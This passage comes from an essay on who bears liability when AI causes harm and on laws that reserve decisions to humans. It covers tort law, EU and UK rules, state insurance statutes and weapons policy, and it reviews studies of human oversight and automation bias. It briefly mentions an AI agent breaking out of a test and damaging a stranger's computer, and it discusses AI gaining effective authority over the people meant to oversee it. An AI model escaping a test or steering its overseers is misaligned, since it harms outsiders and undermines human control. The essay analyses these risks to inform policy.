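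The rules also differ in which uses of AI they discourage. Suppose the AI provides a service that would not otherwise exist and is worth $10m a year, all of which the developer and the hospitals collect in fees. The service costs $14.8m a year, made up of $4m in precautions and $10.8m in injuries to patients, so it does more harm than good. Under negligence, the developer and the hospitals pay only for the precautions, so they keep $6m and run the service. If they also had to pay for the injuries, they would drop it. If the service were worth $20m, they would run it under either rule.

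Strict liability can also backfire when the AI replaces people. Suppose careful radiologists would have caused 90 injuries on the same cases, costing $18m. If hospitals always pay for injuries when an AI was involved, but otherwise pay only when a human was careless, the AI adds $10.8m to their costs and the radiologists add nothing. The hospitals may well keep the radiologists, even though the AI is safer. If they had to pay for every injury, whoever or whatever read the scan, they would compare $18m for the radiologists with $14.8m for the AI and choose the AI. The case for strict liability is therefore much better when it also covers the people the AI would replace.

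### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

English law mostly follows the first row of the table. In its July 2026 statement, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that existing law can deal with AI harms without a special regime. The law firm Clyde & Co explains in *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) that the taskforce expects firms to keep dividing losses among themselves mainly by contract. For example, a developer may exclude liability for what a customer does with its model and make the customer responsible for testing and supervision.

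An injured patient hasn't signed any of these contracts and generally has to prove negligence. If nobody was negligent, the patient usually bears the loss, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Strict liability will rarely help, since the British statute probably doesn't cover software on its own.

The taskforce also confirmed that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI (Mandagere, *You could be liable for not using AI*, 2026). Its final statement adds a section on non-delegable duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely and an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce thinks that anyone who owes such a duty is likely to be liable if an AI causes harm they had to protect people against, even if they were not negligent in allowing the AI to be used (*AI and liability: UKJT publishes its final statement*,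 2026).

It isn't clear how far the hospital's liability extends. English courts have usually treated a non-delegable duty as a duty to see that the work is done carefully, so the claimant had to show that whoever did the work was careless. If judges ask whether a careful radiologist would have found the bleed, the hospital pays only for missed bleeds that meet that test, and patients bear the loss from the rest. The last row of the table assumes a reading more generous to patients.

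The other important addition concerns causation. Suppose that, through carelessness, the developer set the alert threshold too high, the hospital cut the time for reading each scan, and a contractor lowered the quality of the images. Together these failures led to the missed bleed, but none was necessary or sufficient by itself. Under the "but for" test, all three parties could escape liability. English law sometimes accepts proof that a breach "materially contributed to the damage" instead, and the taskforce saw no reason in principle why courts should not do the same for AI. This only helps with claims against parties that broke a duty of care, so it would not help the 54 patients in the example.

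The taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input, Pinsent Masons reports. But it also thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. Slaughter and May adds that these developers are unlikely to be liable for misuse by criminals unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they should have prevented the misuse. Most of the risk therefore seems to fall on the firm that turns a general-purpose model into a product that acts by itself.

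An injured person's own carelessness can reduce the award. The taskforce's example is a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing that it leads through serious hazards that another route would avoid.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, imposes strict liability for defective products. It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and treats the developer as a manufacturer. A hospital also counts as a manufacturer if it develops an AI for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's and puts it into service. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Contracts cannot exclude this liability towards the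 injured person, and national law cannot cap it.

Whether the 54 patients get their money depends on the meaning of "defect". A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm's is, the court has to consider whether it failed at that purpose, which should help a patient whose bleed the detector missed. But the public can hardly expect a detector that never misses, and a product does not become defective merely because a better one arrives. If a court finds that the improved AI was as safe as anyone could expect, the patients bear the $10.8m, as they would under negligence.

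American law has a similar limit. *How should AI liability work?*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, notes that in 1998 an influential guide for judges adopted a test for design defects that weighs a product's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability.

The directive's larger contribution may be to proof. It requires courts to make the following presumptions, each of which the defendant can rebut:

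| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
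| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The last one matters most for AI. Courts are to consider how complex the technology is, and machine learning is one of the examples given. A claimant can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the AI works. In the shared miss, where both the AI and the radiologist report a clear scan, the patient could sue the developer, but would have to show that a defect probably existed and probably contributed to the injury. The radiologist's mistake would not reduce what the developer owes the patient. In the overruled alert, the AI was right, so there is no defect and the patient has to seek compensation from the hospital.

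The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts it with JPMorgan's decision that customers bear losses caused by the bank's AI agent. The directive wouldn't help those customers, or a person who lost a loan because of a bad credit score.

Governments have been slow to write the directive into national law, which they must do by 9 December. In late summer 2026, the law firm Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished (*EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Twelve more states had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no visible progress. Austria's parliament still had no government bill before it on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). A directive does not by itself impose duties on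 private firms, so people injured in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on its older law or claim against the state. Northern Ireland also has to adopt the new rules, according to *Transposition Time* by the law firm CMS. Patients there may soon have claims against software developers that patients in England do not have.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law, the *EU AI Liability Directive*, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would still have required fault, and its recitals limit it to the burden of proof in claims for damage caused by AI. It could have made claims easier against careless deployers and for some losses that the Product Liability Directive excludes.

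The withdrawal is still controversial. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament in which Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". That is an argument for strict liability, which already protects the charger's owner but was not part of the withdrawn proposal. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the Act is meant to prevent harm, and it does not settle who compensates people who are harmed anyway.

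Van Sparrentak's demand for rules that cover testing and development addresses a clearer gap. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents with AI agents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm done before a commercial launch. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never marketed the product or put it into service. An agent that breaks out during a test and damages a stranger's computer may therefore fall outside the directive.

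### When nobody has the evidence

An injured person with a good claim may be unable to show what the AI did, and sometimes the organisation with the legal duty can't either. Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), explain that companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, the prompt, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds that shaped the result. The provider may also replace the model without the customer doing anything. A hospital that tested its AI in spring may be using a different model by autumn and have no record of which version read a particular scan.

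Under the Product Liability Directive, a claimant with a plausible case can demand the relevant evidence from the defendant. A court can require the defendant to compile the evidence and present it in an understandable form. The court will presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, or if the product cannot keep logs that the law requires. However, the defendant only has to hand over what it has, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the patient sues the developer, the hospital or a cloud company may hold the missing records. The same difficulty arises in England, where the taskforce accepts that "liability gaps" may emerge over proof of causation, according to the Law Gazette.

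Under a non-delegable duty, the patient can recover damages from the hospital without proving the developer's part in the error. The hospital has to prove that part if it wants its money back from the developer. It is better placed than the patient to do so because it can insist on proper logs before it signs the contract. This is a good reason to make the deployer pay first even when the developer is the cheapest cost avoider.

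### Harm that nobody foresaw

A developer with excellent records may still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. In American law, this argument can end a negligence case before a jury hears it. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard dislodged a passenger's package of fireworks, which fell, exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty of care because nobody could have foreseen that the guard's act would endanger her. States such as Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, but most still do.

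Much then depends on how one describes the harm. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Cecil Abungu, a research affiliate of the Institute for Law and AI, imagines an agent that schedules operations and wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The family's lawyer will say that a scheduling error harmed a patient, which was foreseeable, while the developer's lawyer will describe the strange chain of steps inside the agent and say that nobody could have predicted it.

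Abungu wants judges to use the broader description when they decide whether a duty exists. In his view, they should accept in general that autonomous agents can injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment, which means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. The jury would still look at the details when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, would instead broaden foreseeability when deciding whether the harm was too remote. In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Maarten Herbosch likewise thinks it is enough that a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm.

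Abungu's main reason is that developers choose opaque systems when they could use simpler methods, such as decision trees. He answers the objection that the whole industry works this way by saying that courts have often found an industry's customs too careless.

A better reply is that the Hand formula favours an opaque network that misses 20 bleeds in every 1,000 over a transparent decision tree that misses 200. The developer did choose the network, but that was the right choice. Abungu's argument shows that the developer created the risk and should have to answer for it in court. It doesn't show that the developer was careless, so patients injured by a careful developer's AI won't get compensation by relying on it.

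Strict liability only partly solves the problem. *Insuring emerging risks* notes that American law imposes it on abnormally dangerous activities, but only for foreseeable harms. Under the EU's directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. But the directive excuses manufacturers if the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. The two provisions are compatible if the excuse applies only when science as a whole could not have revealed the defect, and not whenever a manufacturer is surprised by one output. Countries may remove the excuse. According to Reed Smith, Finland does so and Germany mostly keeps it, so the same unknown defect could lead to compensation in Helsinki but not in Berlin.

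### Harm larger than the firm's assets

Liability deters a firm only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer has assets of $10bn, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its AI will cause a disaster costing $100bn. The expected harm is $100m a year, but the developer can lose at most $10bn, so its own expected loss is only $10m a year. The same weakness in the AI causes a minor accident every two years on average, with $5m of damage each time, which adds $2.5m a year to both figures.

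A precaution costing $30m a year would halve both risks. It would prevent $51.25m of expected harm but save the developer only $6.25m in expected payments. The precaution is worth buying, but a developer that considers only its own finances will not buy it, even under strict liability.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes collecting some of the money in advance. When an AI causes a small accident that could have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the part of the larger risk that the developer could never pay for. In the example, that part is $90m a year. With one small accident every two years, the court would have to add $180m to each $5m award. The precaution would then save the developer the full $51.25m a year, so the developer would buy it.

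American law would have to change considerably for this to happen. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, while in the example they are 36 times as much. The court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the right amount would be $18m instead of $180m, and it is hard to see how a jury could tell which probability was correct.

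Weil also proposes compulsory insurance. An insurer that has to cover the full $100bn would charge for the whole risk, and should offer a discount of about $50m a year to a developer that takes the precaution. Insurance has two advantages over punitive damages. The developer pays before anything has gone wrong, and the company estimating the risk loses money if its estimate is too low.

Insurers may not be able to offer that much cover. They normally rely on accidents happening separately, but Clyde & Co warns that one defect in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Douglas adds that black-box systems make foreseeability and causation difficult for the industry. Compulsory insurance therefore works best for harms that exceed one firm's assets but that insurers can still cover. The EU's directive also allows governments to set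 up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people injured by a manufacturer that has gone bankrupt.

For harm too large for insurers to cover, Weil relies on punitive damages, which require a small accident to happen first. If the first serious accident is the $100bn one, the developer will have paid no punitive damages beforehand, and most of the victims will receive no compensation from it.

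## Decisions that the law reserves to humans

Liability rules determine who pays after an AI makes a bad decision. Legislators can also forbid people in advance from letting an AI make certain decisions, or from letting it make them alone. Many such rules are older than modern AI, and they differ considerably in how much power they give the human.

### Formal and effective authority

*Formal authority* is the legal power to approve, refuse or reverse a decision. *Effective authority* is the practical ability to use that power, which takes time, information, skill and freedom to refuse. Suppose a radiologist has to sign every report that a hospital's AI drafts. With 120 scans in an eight-hour shift, the radiologist has four minutes for each. If the hospital raises the number to 960, the radiologist has the same formal authority but only 30 seconds per scan, which leaves little time to do anything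 except sign. The hospital could also weaken radiologists' effective authority by reprimanding those who disagree with the AI too often.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes the right to make decisions in a company from actual control over them. In their model, a boss has the right to choose a project but may know less about the options than a subordinate. If their interests are close enough, an uninformed boss does best to accept the subordinate's proposal, so the subordinate effectively decides. An AI that knows more than its overseer is in the subordinate's position and can gain effective authority without any change in the law.

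### Five kinds of rule

*Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, sorts the rules that favour humans into five kinds. The table gives one American rule for each.

| What the rule settles | Example | What the human has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Only licensed surveyors may do surveying in North Carolina | Hold the licence |
| Who must be present | A freight train needs two crew members | Be on board |
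| Who decides | Only a licensed health professional may refuse certain insurance requests in Washington State | Review the case and decide |
| Who controls the machine | A commercial airliner needs a pilot and a copilot, however much the autopilot flies | Stay at the controls |
| Who bears responsibility | Corporate officers certify the company's regulatory filings | Sign, and answer for errors |

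The third kind gives a person formal authority over a particular decision, but the others may not. For example, a second crew member on a train might have no say over what the train's software does.

Rinehart considers licensing the strongest form of exclusion, because a machine cannot qualify for a licence, and about a fifth of jobs require formal certification. A federal court has upheld North Carolina's licensing rule against drone operators whose maps and models counted as unlicensed surveying. Those operators were human, but a company selling maps made entirely by software would presumably face the same rule. It could get around the rule by hiring one licensed surveyor to sign the maps, though the surveyor would not necessarily be in charge of the work.

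### Human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess borrowers or job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text as of July 2026, the developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The developer either builds the oversight measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to adopt. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

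- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The last two items give overseers formal authority. The first three provide some of the information and skill needed for effective authority, but the article sets no minimum time per case. Deployers have a separate duty to provide competent overseers. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) treats this duty as a natural extension of data protection and employment law.

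The overseer does not normally have to approve each decision. A bank could let software reject loan applications by itself and still comply with Article 14, as long as a competent person can monitor the software and step in. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, though, where a false match may do the most harm.

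Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the Act concentrates on developers and so does too little about design and context as causes of over-reliance. Context matters in the example of the radiologist with 960 scans, where the developer can warn about automation bias but the hospital sets the workload.

Article 14 does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. An AI that reads brain scans will probably fall under the later date.

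Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the provision behind the SCHUFA ruling, has applied since 2018. It instead gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such decisions if it needs them for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

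If a bank's software turns down a borrower, the borrower can use Article 22 of the GDPR to have a human review the case. Article 14 of the AI Act gives the borrower no such right, because it regulates how the system is built and overseen. Article 14 still applies when a human genuinely takes part in the decision, but Article 22 does not, which gives banks an incentive to add a token reviewer. Europe's data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidelines under which a reviewer counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the result.

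### Insurers that refuse to pay for treatment

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before a treatment (*prior authorisation*). Several states now require a human to take part in denials. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists this year's statutes, and the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes the human reviewer's task in four of them.

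| Law | In force from | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| Washington SB 5395 | 11 June 2026 | A licensed physician or health professional evaluates the clinical issues and makes any refusal on grounds of medical necessity |
| Iowa HF 2635 | 1 July 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer makes any refusal or downgrade |
| Alabama SB 63 | 1 October 2026 | Take part in the decision, which AI may not make alone |
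| Colorado HB 26-1139 | 1 January 2027 | A competent licensed clinician or other regulated professional reviews and approves the refusal |
| Georgia SB 444 | 1 January 2027 | A clinical peer takes part in the review, and AI may not supersede that person's judgement |
| Utah SB 319 | 1 January 2027 | The reviewer uses independent medical judgement and does not rely solely on any other source |
| Illinois SB 3114 | 1 January 2028 | A person makes or reviews every decision to cut a claim to a cheaper billing code |

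Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025. The Texas law goes further than most. According to the American Medical Association's *State legislative update*, it bars automated systems from making a refusal "wholly or partly", whereas Nebraska's only bars AI from being the sole basis for one. A law can have this effect without mentioning AI. The *State AI Health Tracker* lists a 2017 Arkansas statute that leaves refusals to licensed physicians, so an insurer there could not let software make them.

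Washington's law is among the most detailed. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), which passed both chambers with no votes against, allows algorithms to approve requests for care but not to refuse them on medical grounds without human review. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The refusal must state the credentials and specialties of the provider who had clinical oversight. In Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026), the sponsor, Tina Orwall, said that only physicians should refuse care because "they've taken an oath to do no harm".

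These laws do not settle how carefully the reviewer has to look. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz says in *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* (Tahir and Sausser, 2026) that most of the state bills he had seen require a human to sign off without specifying what that means. Washington's list of things to consider is an improvement, but insurers still have a financial incentive to review as little as the law allows. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests a month and its AI approves 8,000. If doctors spend ten minutes on each of the other 2,000, the insurer pays for 333 hours of their time. If they spend 30 seconds on each, it pays for about 17. These laws also don't protect people in the self-insured plans that many employers use, because states cannot regulate those plans.

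### California's attempt to cover infrastructure

California's SB 833 would have reserved far more decisions to humans. It would have applied to state agencies that use AI to operate or control critical infrastructure, such as power, water and transport. The last version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), would have required a human to monitor the system in real time and approve any plan or action before the system carried it out.

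If the agency's oversight staff found that prior approval would substantially disrupt the system, however, the agency could review the system's actions periodically instead. Approval is most disruptive when a system acts quickly and often, as software balancing an electricity grid does, so the bill would have allowed the weakest oversight where the AI acted most independently. That may have been unavoidable, since nobody can approve thousands of adjustments an hour, but it considerably weakened the bill's central promise.

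The state Senate passed SB 833 in June 2025, but the Assembly's appropriations committee held it back on 13 August 2026, and it died with the session. Cost was one concern. The California Legislature estimated in an analysis that the bill could cost the state's firefighting agency hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, depending on staffing. The sponsor, Jerry McNerney, had meanwhile tried a narrower bill, SB 1011, on electricity and gas utilities (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*). That bill went to the inactive file in May 2026 at McNerney's request, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026).

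### AI in the boardroom

Company law has reserved decisions to humans for much longer, usually without machines in mind. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, every director must be a *natural person*, meaning a human. British law requires at least one director to be a natural person. The others can be companies, but not AIs, because an AI is not a legal person.

Some firms have announced AI board members all the same. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, said it had given a seat to VITAL, a program that analysed biotechnology companies. VITAL was not legally a director, but the human directors agreed not to make investments that its analysis didn't support. Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company gave an AI a non-voting observer's seat in 2024, and Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund announced in 2025 that its AI would have a vote.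 Under a rule like Delaware's, such a vote has no legal force, and a resolution passes only if enough human directors support it.

Unlike the hurried radiologist, VITAL had no formal authority, but its arrangement with the directors amounted to a veto. Under British law, a person whose instructions the directors habitually follow can be a *shadow director* and owe duties to the company. An AI cannot be a shadow director either, so responsibility stays with the human directors, who have a duty to exercise independent judgement. If they always do what the AI recommends, they may breach that duty even when its recommendations are good.

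### The use of force

Many governments and campaigners want a human to keep control over lethal force. *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), by the British campaign group Article 36, explains that this is difficult because an autonomous weapon strikes whatever fits a general target profile. The person who activates it may not know which target it will hit, or exactly when and where.

*Meaningful human control* is the usual name for what these groups want, but it has no agreed definition. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' understanding of how the weapon behaves a key component. The International Committee of the Red Cross has long recommended limits on the kinds of target a weapon may attack, and on the area and length of time in which it may operate. Under such limits, an officer might send a drone over ten square kilometres of empty desert for half an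 hour to destroy radar stations. The drone picks the station, but the officer has already ruled out almost everything that could go wrong. An officer who has 20 seconds to approve each target that an AI proposes in a crowded city has formal authority over every strike, but quite possibly less control than the officer who sent the drone.

Diplomats have not agreed on whether indirect human control of a weapon is enough. The draft UN text uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the chair asking whether people can exercise that control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. Turkey said, according to a UN transcript, that such phrases create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

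American policy is more loosely worded. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires that commanders and operators of autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could satisfy this through decisions made before launch, without anyone approving each strike. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, in June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego warned that a hasty revision could weaken human judgement over force.

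The Senate Armed Services Committee moved in the other direction that month. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the committee's draft defence bill would write the "appropriate levels" wording into statute. The bill would also forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't explain what human judgement would involve. A statute would be harder for a president to rewrite than a directive, but an undefined phrase leaves most of the choice with the Pentagon either way.

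On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons told a group of government experts to draft rules on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. They put off deciding whether the rules will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. A binding rule from this forum looks unlikely as long as either country holds to its position.

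### The case for reserving decisions

In *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly gave dignity as a reason for having accountable clinicians make decisions about care, particularly refusals. It found that AI systems "cannot comprehend the full breadth and depth of the human experience". This reasoning depends on the idea that someone who is refused treatment is owed the attention of a person who understands what the refusal means. A clinician who glances at the file for 30 seconds doesn't provide that. Colorado also allows AI to help speed up approvals, which suggests that legislators didn't consider every decision by a machine an indignity. The argument works better if only a refusal has to be justified to the person who receives it, and that seems to be closer to what they had in mind.

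Another reason to reserve a decision to humans is that people can contest it by arguing with whoever made it. But a right of appeal to a human also allows this while letting a machine make the first decision, and Article 22 takes roughly that approach. Many people never appeal, however. If 200 of the insurer's 2,000 monthly refusals are wrong, one in ten of the wrongly refused patients appeals, and the reviewer corrects every error, 180 patients still go without treatment they should have had.

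Reserving a decision to a human also gives the authorities someone to sanction. A doctor can lose a licence and a director can be disqualified, whereas an AI has nothing comparable to lose. The company can already be liable, so naming a human mainly adds a deterrent, which works only if that person could have decided otherwise. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that laws such as the AI Act and SB 833 require a human to be present without ensuring that the human can oversee anything, and that the overseer then becomes a "liability sponge" for the system's failures. The criticism fits a law that requires only a signature, but it is a little unfair to Article 14 of the AI Act, which lists abilities the overseer must have.

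### The case against

The first drawback is the time reviewers must spend. Insurers also complain that a patchwork of state rules diverts effort from patients, as Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, a trade group, told the reporters Tahir and Sausser. But insurers may object to more than the patchwork. A Rhode Island senator whose bill on AI refusals insurers had opposed told the same reporters of "tremendous opposition" to any regulation of prior authorisation and similar tactics.

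Reserving work to a profession also protects its members from competition. *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) concerned a licensing board, run mostly by practising dentists, that had ordered non-dentists to stop selling cheaper teeth whitening. The US Supreme Court held that the board was not automatically immune from competition law. A profession that helps decide which tasks need a human has the same conflict of interest when AI services charge less for those tasks.

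The most serious objection to reserving a decision to humans is that they may decide worse than the AI. In the earlier example, radiologists miss 50 of every 1,000 bleeds and the AI misses 20, so a law that makes radiologists decide unaided leads to 30 more missed bleeds per 1,000. If they see the AI's report and always follow it, no extra bleeds are missed, but the radiologists no longer decide anything. Reserving the decision improves the result only if they overrule the AI mostly when it is wrong. How often human reviewers do that is an empirical question.

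The case for reserving a decision to a human also depends on how much harm the human's mistakes can do. Under Washington's law, the AI can approve treatment by itself, so a reviewer who overrules a proposed refusal gets a patient treated. If the reviewer is mistaken, the insurer usually just pays for care the patient didn't need. That mistake is fairly cheap, so reserving refusals to humans is easy to defend even if the AI is the better judge. In some other settings, the law cannot make the human's mistakes harmless by choosing which answer to reserve. A radiologist who overrules an AI can cause serious harm either by missing a bleed or by withholding t-PA from a patient who needs it. An officer who vetoes a strike on a suspected target may save a civilian, but one who hesitates over an incoming missile may lose a ship.

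## Whether a human reviewer can exercise final authority

Long before current AI, psychologists studied how well people in aviation, medicine and the armed forces catch a machine's mistakes. Their results are mostly discouraging, though some suggest what would help.

### What a reviewer needs

To exercise effective authority, a reviewer needs time, information, skill, freedom to refuse, and attention when the error arrives, which may be after hundreds of correct reports. The information has to include something other than the AI's output, such as the scan the AI interpreted, and the skill has to include knowing where the AI tends to fail. Four of these five rarely make up for the lack of the other. For example, an unhurried expert who sees only an outdated record will probably approve the wrong decision.

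Reviewers can lack the freedom to reject a system's recommendation even if no manager objects. Htin describes social workers who use predictive software in child welfare cases. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, but also for any discrimination that results from following it. Following the software is often safer for the social worker, because colleagues would have done the same.

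### Following a machine that has just failed

In an experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology, volunteers followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher steered the robot, and for some volunteers it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. While they were inside the conference room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the signposted doorway they had come in by.

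In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) report that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, though half had just watched it perform badly. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports 42 volunteers in total and adds that people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Htin overstates the result by saying that every participant headed for a blocked exit.

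The volunteers were mostly students. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations for their behavior. They may have known they were in no real danger, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. The robot's advice was also not absurd, since a back exit can be the right one in a fire. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people stopped trusting a robot that made mistakes, so time pressure may partly explain why the volunteers trusted this one.

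*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error caused by automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by withholding t-PA because the AI reported a bleed that isn't there. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a problem because the AI didn't flag it, as may have happened in the shared miss.

### How people and AI perform together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well people did with the AI's help. These comparisons bear on whether people overrule an AI in the right cases. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

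One of the experiments used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%. People who saw the AI's answer before deciding were right 69% of the time, much better than people alone but worse than if they had always accepted the AI's answer. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. The pooled results fit this explanation. People working with AI did better than either alone on tasks where people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI was better.

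Most of that AI was older than today's language models. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new analysis of generative AI based on 420 papers. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, so 0.5 means half the typical spread between individual results.

| Performance of people with AI | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
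| Compared with the better of the two alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

The two analyses share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing. But only 171 of the 1,955 results in the new one include a score for the AI alone, and the results vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital. AI agents also did most of the searching and reading, and the three researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Peer review takes time, so many of the models in those papers are presumably weaker than the ones people now have to oversee. A stronger AI would widen the gap unless reviewers also became better at deciding when to overrule it.

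*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) takes a more favourable view of human oversight in AI-assisted social science. Three experts graded 280 research runs without knowing which set-up had produced them. If the lead researcher refused to approve a study because of a design flaw, the run counted as a success. This is a sensible way to score a veto, but a lead researcher who found a flaw in every study would also score perfectly. Human review is also easier in research than in emergency medicine, where a doctor waiting for a scan report has minutes. A researcher can spend days on one design, and the delay seldom hurts anyone.

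### When attention fades

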